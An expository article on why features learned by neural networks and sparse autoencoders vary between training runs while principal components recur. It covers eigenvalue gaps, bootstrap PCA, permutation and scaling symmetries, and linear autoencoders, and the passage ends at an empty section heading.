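# Why learned features change from one training run to the next, unlike ordered principal components

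## The claim and the terms it uses

Feature learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from example data which quantities to compute from each new input. A neural network that sorts satellite photographs may compute hundreds of such quantities per photograph, none of them chosen by hand. If the network is trained again from different random starting weights, it will usually sort the photographs about as well, but it may compute different quantities. By contrast, principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method that summarises a table of numbers by a few directions, gives the same first component each time it is run on the same table.

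The statistician Kris Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, drew this contrast while asking how scientists could do statistics on features that a network had extracted from images. A biologist who finds that some feature of a tumour image goes with a worse prognosis wants to know whether the feature would turn up again. With learned features it is hard even to say what "again" means. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

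1. Learned features can change from one run to the next. The tenth feature of the first run need have no relationship with the tenth feature of the second.
2. Principal components escape the problem because they come "ordered in a natural way".
3. If each network feature specialised in one recognisable pattern, an analyst might find that pattern again in the second run, wherever it had moved to, and pair the two features.
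4. Network features are distributed. Many neurons, responding to colours, shapes and edges, jointly encode a highway in a satellite image, and no single one of them stands for the highway.
5. So it is not easy to say that a given neuron in the first run matches any neuron, or group of neurons, in the second.

The second premise combines an observation, that components recur, with an explanation, that they recur because they have an order. The explanation could be wrong even if the observation is right. Ordering lets the analyst match components between runs, but it does not make the matched components point in the same direction. A program that picked ten directions at random and sorted them by variance would return an ordered list, but a different one on every run. The fourth premise is a matter of degree, since a network could have some specialised neurons among the distributed ones. The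 conclusion is about single neurons or small groups of them, so two whole layers could still carry the same information on different axes, a possibility Sankaran went on to test.

### Runs, seeds and the table of features

A run is one training of a model, from its starting weights to its final weights. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, above all the starting weights. A neuron is one coordinate of a network layer and has one activation value per input. A feature is any learned quantity computed from an input, whether a neuron's activation, a direction in a layer, or an entry in the kind of learned dictionary described below.

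Recording the values of *L* features of a trained network on *n* inputs gives a table **Z** with *n* rows and *L* columns. A second training run gives a second table. If the inputs are the same and in the same order, row 10 describes the same input in both tables, but column 10 may describe unrelated features.

In ordinary statistics, unlike in feature learning, the columns of a table keep their meaning from study to study while the rows change. A new study of hospital patients has different patients in its rows, but its blood pressure column still records blood pressure. Sankaran (2022) made this point in a follow-up paper, *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings*, about classical methods for measuring uncertainty, which allow for new rows but take the columns as given.

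### Three ways of getting features

Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each row of a table as a point in space. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, so PCA orders the components by variance. A component's direction changes less under small changes in the data when the eigenvalue gap, the difference in variance between that component and its neighbours, is larger.

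An autoencoder is a network with two halves, an encoder that turns the input into a code, usually a short one, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt version. The features are the coordinates of the code, and the standard objective does not distinguish one coordinate from another. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) analyzes the simplest case, where both halves are linear. With *K* code coordinates, the best such autoencoder finds the same subspace (the set of all weighted sums of a group of directions) as the first *K* principal components, but it finds the components themselves only up to an invertible linear map. Multiplying the code by any invertible matrix *T* and the decoder by *T*⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so swapped, flipped, rotated and stretched codes are all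 equally good. Rippel and colleagues treat this as a practical problem because the solution that training reaches is extremely sensitive to the starting weights, which makes experiments hard to compare.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually takes the activations of an already trained network as input. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with an activation (how strongly it is present on this input) and a decoder vector (its direction). Researchers use SAEs largely because they hope latents will be specialised where neurons are distributed. If they are, the third premise would apply to latents and matching should work. The share of latents that match varies a good deal. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches across seeds for 91.8% of the latents in a dictionary of 512 and for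 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768.

### Two older versions of the problem

Statisticians met this difficulty well before deep learning, and Sankaran names two cases. One is label switching. For example, a clustering program might use exam marks in six subjects to divide a few hundred pupils into two numbered groups. The stronger pupils could be group 1 on one run and group 2 on the next, even though the division and the quality of the fit are the same. With *m* interchangeable groups there are *m*! possible numberings, which is 120 for five groups and more than 3.6 million for ten. According to *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026), the standard response is to run the fitting procedure and sort out the labels afterwards.

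Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, argues that label switching barely counts as a failure of identification. The data can determine the set of groups, and their numbering is an artefact of how people write the model down. An analyst therefore cannot treat the first estimated group as an estimate of the first true group. A descriptive label, such as "the group with the largest variance", does identify a particular group, although the analyst still has to check which estimated group it applies to. Order identifies components in PCA in much the same way.

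The second case, factor analysis, has a worse problem. It models each pupil's marks *Y* as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors *F*, plus noise:

*Y* = *μ* + *ΛF* + *ε*

Here *μ* holds the average marks, *Λ* the weights (the "loadings") and *ε* the noise. Suppose one fit produces a language factor and a number factor. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives a factor for overall ability and another for leaning towards language over number. Renumbering the factors cannot turn the first pair into the second. In symbols, a rotation *R* replaces *F* by *RF* and *Λ* by *ΛR*ᵀ, the two rotations cancel, and the model predicts exactly the same marks. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras, 2020) explains that the data fix the loadings only up to such transformations. Swapping two factors or flipping the sign of one are special cases.

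The usual factor model gives all factors the same variance. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras point out that if the variances are unequal, the factors can no longer be rotated freely, though they can still be permuted. Unless a rotation merely swaps two uncorrelated factors of unequal variance or flips their signs, it makes them correlated, which the model does not allow. An analyst can then deal with the permutations by sorting. *Bayesian integrative factor analysis methods, with application in nutrition and genomics data* (2025) mentions reordering factors by the variance they explain as a step to take after fitting. Sorting therefore only labels directions that the unequal variances have already fixed, whereas according to the second premise of the argument about PCA, order does both.

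### Identifiable and stable

A feature is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely, except for stated harmless changes such as a flipped sign. It is stable if training again recovers it within a stated tolerance. Writers often conflate identifiability, which is a property of the problem, with stability, which describes what happens when the problem is solved again.

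In textbook statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions for the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, adapt this to networks. Consider every setting of the weights that minimises the expected loss, as if data were unlimited. Each setting *θ* gives a function *f*_θ from inputs to features. The features are identifiable up to a group of transformations *H*, with tolerance *ε*, if for any two of these settings *θ* and *θ′* some *h* in *H* satisfies

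‖*f*_θ − *h* ∘ *f*_θ′‖ ≤ *ε*

The claim's meaning depends mostly on the choice of *H*. If *H* contains every rotation, two runs can count as having the same features even when no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. If *H* contains only permutations and sign flips, the neurons have to correspond one to one. Nelson and colleagues doubt that a stricter match can generally be expected, since there is no reasonable way to order learned features or choose their signs. PCA is the exception for order, because its components can be ranked by variance.

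They also distinguish agreement between runs (statistical identifiability) from recovery of some real hidden cause of the data (structural identifiability). Every run could produce the same features even if those features corresponded to nothing in the world. The contrast with PCA depends only on agreement between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, similarly separates the problem of SAEs' sensitivity to the seed from the question of whether a dictionary recovers "true" features, if there are any.

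Neither identifiability nor stability implies the other. A linear autoencoder has infinitely many equally good solutions, yet two runs from the same seed give the same features if the computation is deterministic. A problem may also have a single best solution that training fails to reach, stopping somewhere different each time. A change in features between runs therefore does not by itself show that the objective fails to determine them.

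A claim about stability also needs to specify what stays the same. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) defines stability as how much random factors in training change some metric, such as the loss on held-out text. The study compared ten runs of a language model at each of five sizes and found that accuracy was mostly consistent. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Runs with similar accuracy can therefore give different answers, and similar accuracy is even weaker evidence that neuron 10 does the same thing in each run.

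### What changes when training is repeated

"Training it again" can mean at least three things. A new seed on the same data gives new starting weights. A new data order rearranges the same examples, which matters because networks usually learn from small batches, one after another. A new data sample contains different examples from the same source.

One seed often controls both the starting weights and the data order, as it does in the main runs that van der Wal and colleagues released. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used separate seeds for the final layer's starting weights and for the data order, with a training run for every combination. The two sources produced similar spreads in performance, each only slightly below the overall spread. A larger experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) covered 4,000 runs of 64 passes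 through the data. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158% when only the starting weights varied, and 0.160% when the data order and the random alterations to the training images varied too. One source alone can produce nearly all of the variation, so the sources' separate effects do not sum to the total. In shorter training runs, slightly changing a single starting weight was enough to make two networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. All of these measurements are of outputs, and features could change more or less than outputs do.

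Fixing every seed may still not give the same network twice. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points to tiny differences in low-level computation, which amounted to 0.003% of a single operation's output in one test. No seed controls these differences, and an experimenter can only switch them on or off. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the weights of different runs on a graphics processor diverged within 100 steps with everything else held constant.

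Labels on published models are sometimes wrong. The PolyPythias "weight-seed" models were meant to differ only in their starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these models had not used different initialisation seeds, and trained replacements. Changing the data order can also change more than the order. The PolyPythias code shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new order produces sequences that appear in no other run.

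Exact PCA on a fixed table has no starting weights or seed, and the order of the rows makes no difference, so only new data can change its components. Statisticians can imitate new data by redrawing the rows at random. Sankaran's 2022 paper describes how the principal axes can then flip or, despite their natural order, swap places. The analyst has to align the results before comparing them, often by Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points closest to another.

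The original comparison is lopsided because PCA is deterministic, so only the network can change when both are rerun on identical data. Any deterministic program would pass the same test, even one that always returned the first three columns of the table. Sankaran's own experiments retrained the networks on resampled data, which is nearer to a fair comparison but does not isolate the effect of the seed. A more informative test of principal components is to repeat PCA on a fresh sample, where the result depends on what in the data keeps each component stable.

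## What fixes principal components, and what their order adds

PCA differs from feature learning in more than the order of its components. PCA chooses its axes by maximizing variance while keeping them at right angles to each other, and the order then labels them. The gaps between eigenvalues control how far the axes move when the data change.

### How the data determine the axes

Suppose a table of exam marks has *n* rows, one per student, and *p* columns, one per exam, and each column has been centered by subtracting its average. The covariance matrix *S* has the variance of each exam on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of exams elsewhere. A direction *v* is a list of *p* weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Multiplying each of a student's centered marks by its weight and adding the results gives that student a single score, and the variance of these scores across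 students is *v*ᵀ*Sv*. The first principal component is the direction *v* that maximizes this variance.

Setting the derivative of *v*ᵀ*Sv* − *λ*(*v*ᵀ*v* − 1) to zero, where the second term keeps the length of *v* at 1, gives

*Sv* = *λv*

A direction *v* that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of *S*, and *λ* is its eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by *S* only rescales it. Since *v*ᵀ*Sv* = *λv*ᵀ*v* = *λ*, the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction, so the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix such as *S* always has *p* eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the later components are the remaining eigenvectors in descending order of eigenvalue.

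Any direction is a mixture of these eigenvectors, *v* = *c*₁*v*₁ + … + *c*ₚ*v*ₚ, where the squares of the *c*'s sum to 1. The variance along it is

*v*ᵀ*Sv* = *c*₁²*λ*₁ + *c*₂²*λ*₂ + … + *c*ₚ²*λ*ₚ

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If *λ*₁ is larger than all the others, the average reaches *λ*₁ only when *c*₁² = 1, so the first component must be *v*₁ or −*v*₁. The sign stays open because flipping it reverses every score without changing the variance. The same argument, restricted to directions at right angles to *v*₁, settles the second component, and so on down the list. But if *λ*₁ = *λ*₂, every mixture of *v*₁ and *v*₂ has variance *λ*₁, and PCA has no reason to prefer any of them.

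In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) compare data with unequal variances to an ellipse and data with equal variances to a circle. An observer can find the longest axis of an ellipse but cannot distinguish one direction along it from the opposite direction. A circle has no longest axis to find. When only some of the variances are equal, the corresponding axes can rotate among themselves while the rest stay fixed. They also note that computed eigenvalues are never exactly equal in practice, so a program may return the same arbitrary axes every time.

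The principal components can also be described without ordering them. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the components are the only perpendicular axes on which the scores are uncorrelated. When the axes are the columns of a matrix *V*, uncorrelated scores mean that *V*ᵀ*SV* = *D*, where *D* is diagonal. Multiplying on the left by *V* gives *SV* = *VD*, which is the eigenvector equation for every column at once. Perpendicular axes and uncorrelated scores are both necessary conditions, because many sets of non-perpendicular axes also give uncorrelated scores and many sets of perpendicular axes give correlated ones. A linear autoencoder's standard objective imposes neither condition, so it finds only the subspace.

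### Why the eigenvalue gap matters

A real table is usually a sample from some larger population. Let *S* now be the population's covariance matrix, *Ŝ* the sample's, and *θ* the angle between the *j*th component of one and the *j*th component of the other. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved that

sin *θ* ≤ 2‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖ / min(*λ*ⱼ₋₁ − *λ*ⱼ, *λ*ⱼ − *λ*ⱼ₊₁)

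The covariance error ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖ is the largest difference between sample variance and population variance along any one direction. The denominator is the smaller of the two gaps between the component's eigenvalue and its neighbours' (the first component has only a lower neighbour). Davis and Kahan's 1970 theorem, in the form statisticians generally use, has a denominator that mixes population and sample eigenvalues, so anyone applying it must also show that the sample eigenvalues are well behaved. The newer version uses only the gaps between population eigenvalues.

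The gap enters the formula for a fairly simple reason. Write the sample component *v̂* as a mixture of the population's eigenvectors and multiply it by *S* − *λ*ⱼ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the *v*ⱼ part and multiplies each other part by *λ*ᵢ − *λ*ⱼ, whose size is at least the gap. The parts of *v̂* other than *v*ⱼ have total length sin *θ*, so the result has length at least gap × sin *θ*. But *v̂* is an exact eigenvector of *Ŝ*, with eigenvalue *λ̂*ⱼ, so

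(*S* − *λ*ⱼ*I*)*v̂* = (*S* − *Ŝ*)*v̂* + (*λ̂*ⱼ − *λ*ⱼ)*v̂*

Each term on the right has length at most ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖, because a covariance error of a given size cannot move any eigenvalue by more than that amount. Adding the two terms gives the factor of 2.

To see the effect with two variables, suppose they are uncorrelated in the population, with variances 1 + *g* and 1. The first component then lies along the first variable, and the eigenvalue gap is *g*. In the sample, the two variables have a covariance of *e* = 0.05 by chance. Chance typically produces a covariance of about this size between unrelated variables of variance 1 in a table of 400 rows. The sample covariance matrix then has rows (1 + *g*, *e*) and (*e*, 1), and the first component turns by an angle *θ*, where tan(2*θ*) = 2*e*/*g*.

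| Gap *g* | Turn of the first axis | sin *θ* | Upper bound on sin *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9° | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 22.5° | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 42.1° | 0.67 | 10 |

The same error turns the axis by about 3 degrees when the gap is wide and by about 42 degrees when it is narrow. At *g* = 1 the bound is twice the true value. In the other two rows the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1. The bound can therefore guarantee that a component is stable but cannot show that one is unstable.

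If the gap is zero, any positive *e*, however small, turns the axis by 45 degrees, and any negative *e* turns it 45 degrees the other way, so two samples can give first components at right angles to each other. More data helps only if the gap is not zero. Chance covariances shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows, so a gap one-tenth as wide requires about a hundred times as many rows for the same accuracy.

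Sampling error can also swap two components without rotating either axis. With *g* = 0.01, the true variances are 1.01 and 1. If a sample shows no correlation between the variables but underestimates the first variance by 0.02, the sample variances are 0.99 and 1. PCA then finds the correct axes but lists them in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues use such a swap to show that the constant 2 in their bound cannot be made smaller. In their example, population variances of 3 and 1 become just under 2 and exactly 2 in the sample. The sample's first component is therefore at 90 degrees to the true one, though the covariance error is barely more than half the gap. Real samples usually contain both sorts of error, so nearly tied components tend to rotate and may also swap.

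The bound also has a version for groups of neighbouring components, which depends only on the gaps at the edges of the group. If the variances are 5, 2.01, 2 and 0.5, the second and third components can rotate almost freely within the plane they span. The plane is much more stable, because gaps of 2.99 and 1.5 separate it from the components on either side.

### How units can create or remove a gap

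Marking one exam out of 1,000 instead of 100 multiplies its variance by 100 and pulls the first component towards that exam, even though the students' performance hasn't changed. To avoid this, analysts often divide each column by its standard deviation, which replaces covariances with correlations. This generally changes both the components and the gaps between their variances.

The data fix principal components only once the analyst has chosen the units, because rescaling can make a stable component unstable. In the example with *g* = 1, the population variances are 2 and 1, and a chance covariance of 0.05 or −0.05 leaves the first axis within 3 degrees of the first variable. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation makes both variances 1 and removes the gap between them. The first axis then lies at 45 degrees if the sample correlation happens to be positive and at −45 degrees if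 it happens to be negative, so the first component is no longer identifiable.

### What happens when analysts resample the data

The bootstrap redraws a table's rows at random, with repeats allowed. Sankaran cites Diaconis and Efron's *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics* (1983) as an early case of bootstrapped principal components. Their data were the marks of 88 students on five tests. The closed-book tests were in mechanics and vectors, and the open-book tests were in algebra, analysis and statistics (R Documentation, *Open/Closed Book Examination Data*).

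The first component gave the five tests roughly equal weights, so it was close to a plain average of the marks. Its weights varied only in the second decimal place across bootstrap samples. The second component also had a rank but was much less reliable. It contrasted the open-book average with the closed-book average. That contrast held up under resampling, but the weights were less stable, particularly those on the fourth and fifth tests.

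Fisher, Caffo and colleagues (2014), in *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million*, found a similar pattern in recordings of brain activity from 392 sleeping women. Each recording gave 900 measurements of how much of the signal was slow-wave activity, one for every half minute of the night. The first component was roughly a woman's overall level of slow-wave activity, and it hardly changed between bootstrap samples. The second and third varied considerably more, mostly because of rotations among components two to four, which all described oscillations in the early hours of sleep. The second component had a trough in the first hour and a peak in the second hour, and in many bootstrap samples the trough and peak moved together. The versions that moved furthest looked more like the original third component.

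In brain scans from 352 former factory workers, with almost three million measurements per scan, the first two components varied fairly little and the third varied more. Again, much of the variation in the second and third components was rotation between them.

The bootstrap only estimates how much fresh samples would differ. Fisher and colleagues tested it on simulated data whose true components they knew. They built intervals that should contain the true value of a component's weight 95% of the time. Across 54 combinations of sample size, noise and other settings, the median rate at which the intervals contained the true value was between 93.2% and 98.1%, and the intervals were more accurate when the eigenvalues were well spaced. Every resampled row comes from the original table, so the bootstrap cannot show variation in directions that the original sample missed.

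Sign flips complicate all such comparisons. If a weight is about 0.4 in half the bootstrap samples and about −0.4 in the other half, an interval computed without correcting for this would span zero, making the weight look unknown when only its sign is arbitrary. Fisher and colleagues therefore multiply each bootstrapped component by −1 whenever it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the original. Jackson (1995) replied to critics who suggested that uncorrected flips may have led an earlier study of his to underestimate how many dimensions the data had.

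Order swaps need a different correction. Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, built one into a program for surveys in which people rank statements by how far they agree with them. The analysis looks for groups of people with similar views. After each resample, their program:

1. correlates the new components with the original ones;
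2. moves a new component to a different position if it correlates more strongly, ignoring sign, with the original component there;
3. flips the sign of any component that still correlates negatively with its partner.

They tried this on a classic survey with nine respondents and 33 statements, using 2,000 resamples. They also rotated the components after extracting them, to make them easier to interpret, so this is not a test of plain PCA. It does show that other instability remains after the labels are fixed. Seven of the nine respondents represented the same viewpoint in more than 80% of resamples. The other two did so in 72% and 59%, and their links to all three viewpoints remained very uncertain.

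Some statisticians also use Procrustes alignment to rotate each set of bootstrapped components towards the originals. Fisher and colleagues object that the rotation removes variation that a new sample would produce, and that the rotated axes are no longer solutions to PCA. They argue that someone interested only in the subspace should measure its uncertainty directly. Their objection seems right for any claim about individual components, because rotating a component changes the axis that is supposed to recur, while flipping its sign or changing its position in the order does not.

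Analysts also need to decide how similar two sets of weights must be to count as a match. *Population-referenced multiregional brain-volume profiles associated with performance and concussion history in athletes* uses a congruence score, the cosine of the angle between the two sets. It treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and anything above 0.95 as high. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.85 to about 32. By this standard, similarity in the two-variable example is high at a gap of 1, fair at 0.1 and poor at 0.01, where the cosine is 0.74.

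Narrow gaps seem to be common. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) compared a model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues differ with a simpler one in which they are equal, using a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. With 1,000 rows of data, the simpler model scores better whenever the smaller eigenvalue is less than 21% below the larger. By their formula, this threshold is about 46% for 100 rows and 8% for 10,000, regardless of the number of columns. In all but one of the classic datasets they examined, at least one pair had a gap below the threshold. These pairs included some of the largest eigenvalues, whose components scientists are most likely to interpret.

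That result does not make all of those components arbitrary. The criterion is known to favour simple models, and an older rule from climate science sets a threshold of only 8.6% for 1,000 rows. The formula for *θ* shows how far the axes would turn at each threshold. For bell-curve data with 1,000 rows, a typical chance covariance turns them by 7 or 8 degrees when the true variances are 1 and 0.79, and by about 18 degrees when they are 1 and 0.914. Many analysts would still recognise the component in either case, particularly the first.

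Components can also have exactly equal variance, often because of symmetry. Szwagier and Pennec generated 500 square images from nine wave patterns. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so some patterns had the same variance as their quarter-turned copies. PCA returned mixtures of the two patterns in each such pair and gave every mixture its own rank. Rotating the axes within each pair brought them closer to the original patterns.

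### Testing the role of order

Principal components can be recognised without their order when the gaps between their variances are wide. Suppose an analyst runs PCA on two samples with such gaps, discards the variances and shuffles both lists. Each component in one list will still make a small angle with its counterpart in the other and be nearly at right angles to the rest, so the analyst can pair them. In the two-variable example with a gap of 1, the first sample axis has a cosine of 0.999 with the true first axis and 0.05 with the true second. With a gap of 0.01, the cosines are 0.74 and 0.67, which are too close to pair the axes reliably.

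Order is therefore unnecessary for matching components when their variances are well separated, and it can mislead when the variances are close. In the swap described earlier, where the sample variances were 0.99 and 1, matching by rank pairs each axis with one at right angles to it, while matching by direction pairs them perfectly. Zabala and Pascual's program overrides the ranks for this reason. Matching by direction requires both analyses to use the same variables, such as the same five exams. Two samples from one population meet that requirement automatically.

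Ordering axes by variance is also not enough to fix them. Suppose the variances along the two principal components are 3 and 1. One program places its first axis 30 degrees to one side of the first principal component, another places it 30 degrees to the other side, and each sets its second axis at right angles to its first. Both programs find variances of 2.5 and 1.5, so the order is clear and the same in both, yet their first axes are 60 degrees apart. PCA excludes both solutions because a direction with more variance exists, or equivalently because the scores on these axes are correlated.

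When population eigenvalues are equal, they give no basis for ordering the components. PCA still returns a ranked list, because sample eigenvalues almost never tie exactly. Szwagier and Pennec drew 25 samples from a two-variable population with equal variances, and the first components pointed in all directions, although each was the correct first component of its own sample.

Order and stability still tend to go together because both depend on the gaps between eigenvalues. A wide gap keeps sampling error from rotating the axes or changing their ranks. Someone who mostly looks at the leading components of datasets with wide gaps could therefore easily think the order causes the stability.

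One partial defence of Sankaran's explanation is that PCA does not merely sort its axes at the end. It picks the direction with the most variance before looking for the next one, and this sequence helps to fix the axes. If a program instead looks for the two perpendicular directions with the largest total variance, any rotation within the best plane gives the same total. In the example with variances 3 and 1, the total is 4 at every angle. If the program counts the variance along its first direction twice, the total becomes 5 + 2cos²*φ*, where *φ* is the angle between that direction and the first principal component. This total is largest when *φ* is 0, so treating the two directions unequally singles out the axes. Nested dropout applies a related idea to learned features.

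An order built into the objective fixes the principal components only if their variances differ. If both variances are 2, the total with the first counted twice is 6 at every angle, so the objective doesn't determine the directions.

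## Why a neuron's position in the network carries no meaning

Principal components are numbered in decreasing order of the variance they capture in the data, but a neuron's number only identifies where a program stores its weights. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change the network's output on any input. Ordinary training also treats every position in a layer alike, so a given feature is no more likely to end up at position 10 than at position 400.

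### Changes that leave the function intact

A network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) computes

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂*σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*)

Each row of *W*₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of *W*₂ holds its outgoing weights. The matching entry of *b* is the neuron's bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. The activation function *σ* then acts on each neuron's total separately. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

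Here is a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output, working on the input (2, 1):

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, −3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The output is 4. If the program stores the neurons in the order 3, 1, 2, the contributions become −2, 6 and 0, and the output is still 4. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix *P* replaces *W*₁ with *PW*₁, *b* with *Pb* and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*⁻¹. The output stays the same because *σ* treats every coordinate the same way, so *σ*(*Pz*) = *Pσ*(*z*). *Flat oceans* (2026) notes that the permutation then cancels at the next layer. Three neurons have six possible orders, and a layer of 512 neurons has 512!, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶.

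ReLU neurons can also change scale. For any positive *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* leaves the network's output unchanged. Scaling the first neuron by 10 raises its activation from 3 to 30 and lowers its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.2, so its contribution is still 6.

Tanh neurons cannot change scale in this way, but they can change sign, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). With tanh in place of ReLU, the first neuron has an activation of 0.995 and contributes 1.99. Reversing the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight gives an activation of −0.995 and the same contribution. In a layer of 512 tanh neurons, each order of the neurons therefore has 2⁵¹² equivalent versions, one for each choice of signs.

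Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give one rule that covers these cases. If the activation function turns a linear change to a layer's totals into an invertible linear change to the activations, the next layer's weights can undo it and keep the network's output the same. In deeper networks, the same is true at every hidden layer.

Rescaling a neuron in a ReLU network changes its variance, as with the exam marks, but not the network's function. If neurons were sorted by variance, as PCA sorts its components, rescaling could therefore move one from last place to first. An L2 penalty, which many training runs include, removes this freedom by penalizing the sum of squared weights. Scaling the first neuron by *c* makes its share of the penalty proportional to 2*c*² + 4/*c*², which is lowest when *c* is about 1.19. The neuron then has a definite variance,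 but it can still occupy any of the three places in the list.

### The exchangeability argument

Many equivalent orders exist, but training might still prefer some of them. The following argument rules that out for independent runs of an ordinary network with, say, 512 neurons in a layer:

1. A random number generator draws the starting weights of every neuron in the layer independently from the same distribution. Any reordering of the neurons is therefore as likely a starting point as the original order.
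2. The loss is the same for every order. If two neurons trade places, their gradients trade places with them. The optimiser applies one rule to all neurons, so their updates trade places too.
3. Step 2 holds at every update. If one set of starting weights leads to a certain final network, a reordered set trained on the same batches leads to the same final network with its neurons reordered.
4. All orders of a given final network are therefore equally likely.
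5. Now pick neuron 10 in one finished run and look for the most similar neuron in a second, independent run. By step 4, that neuron is equally likely to be in any of the 512 places.

In a layer of 512 neurons, the chance that neuron 10's closest counterpart in a second run is also number 10 is 1 in 512. On average, about one neuron in the whole layer will have its closest counterpart at the same number, just as if the second run's neurons had been shuffled at random. This is true even if both runs use the same data order, because the argument works for any fixed sequence of batches.

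This argument fails when both runs start from the same weights. If an experimenter changes only the data order, neuron 10 begins identically in both runs and may still be similar across them at the end. The same is true of two models that different teams fine-tune (train further) from one published model. In such cases, agreement between neurons with the same number can come from the shared starting weights, so it is not evidence that the data and objective determine the feature. A labelling mistake such as the one in the PolyPythias "weight-seed" models could therefore lead an analyst to believe that two runs began from different weights and misread their agreement as convergence.

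The argument also depends on a training rule that treats neurons alike. Nested dropout deliberately breaks step 2 by making the network rely more on earlier features. The argument applies only to positions within a layer. A neuron in the first layer cannot be swapped with one in the fifth, and in an image network the location of an activation still corresponds to a region of the picture.

### Linear autoencoders and the principal subspace

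Removing the activation function gives a layer far more freedom than reordering. A linear autoencoder, as explained earlier, finds the principal subspace but not the components themselves, because the decoder can undo any invertible change to the code. With *W*₁ as the encoder, *W*₂ as the decoder and *X* as the data, training minimises

‖*X* − *W*₂*W*₁*X*‖²

The loss depends on the two matrices only through their product, *W*₂*W*₁, so minimizing it can determine the product but not the code. Even the subspace is unique only if the last component it includes has greater variance than the next one.

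Suppose the code has two coordinates and the scores on the first two principal components are *s*₁ and *s*₂. One run could learn the code (*s*₁, *s*₂) and another (*s*₁ + *s*₂, 3*s*₂), which is not a reordering of the first. Both runs rebuild the data equally well, because the second decoder can recover *s*₂ by dividing the second coordinate by 3, then *s*₁ by subtracting *s*₂ from the first coordinate.

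Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that an equal L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder removes some of this freedom. In the simplest case, with one input variable and one code coordinate, the encoder and decoder are single numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Without a penalty, any pair with *w*₁*w*₂ = 1 reconstructs the input perfectly, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the penalty favours equal weights. It also shrinks them a little. If the data's sum of squares is 4 and the penalty's strength is 1, the only solutions are *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.87 and *w*₁ = *w*₂ = −0.87.

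With more coordinates, the penalty similarly rules out stretching and skewing the code, but not rotating it, because rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. At every solution, the decoder is the encoder's transpose, and any two solutions differ by a rotation of the code.

With the L2 penalty, the individual code coordinates are still arbitrary, but the principal directions can be recovered. The penalty shrinks strong directions less than weak ones. If the data's sums of squares along the first two components are 5 and 3 and the penalty's strength is 1, the decoder stretches the first direction by 0.89 and the second by 0.82. Because these amounts differ, a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that a matrix stretches most and least, can separate the two directions however the code is rotated. Kunin and colleagues began their work after an earlier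 paper reported finding principal directions this way, which should have been impossible with the plain loss. They checked the source code and found that training had included an L2 penalty. Fixing the code coordinates takes a further step, such as the unequal penalties in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), which leave only the signs arbitrary.

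### What an activation function rules out

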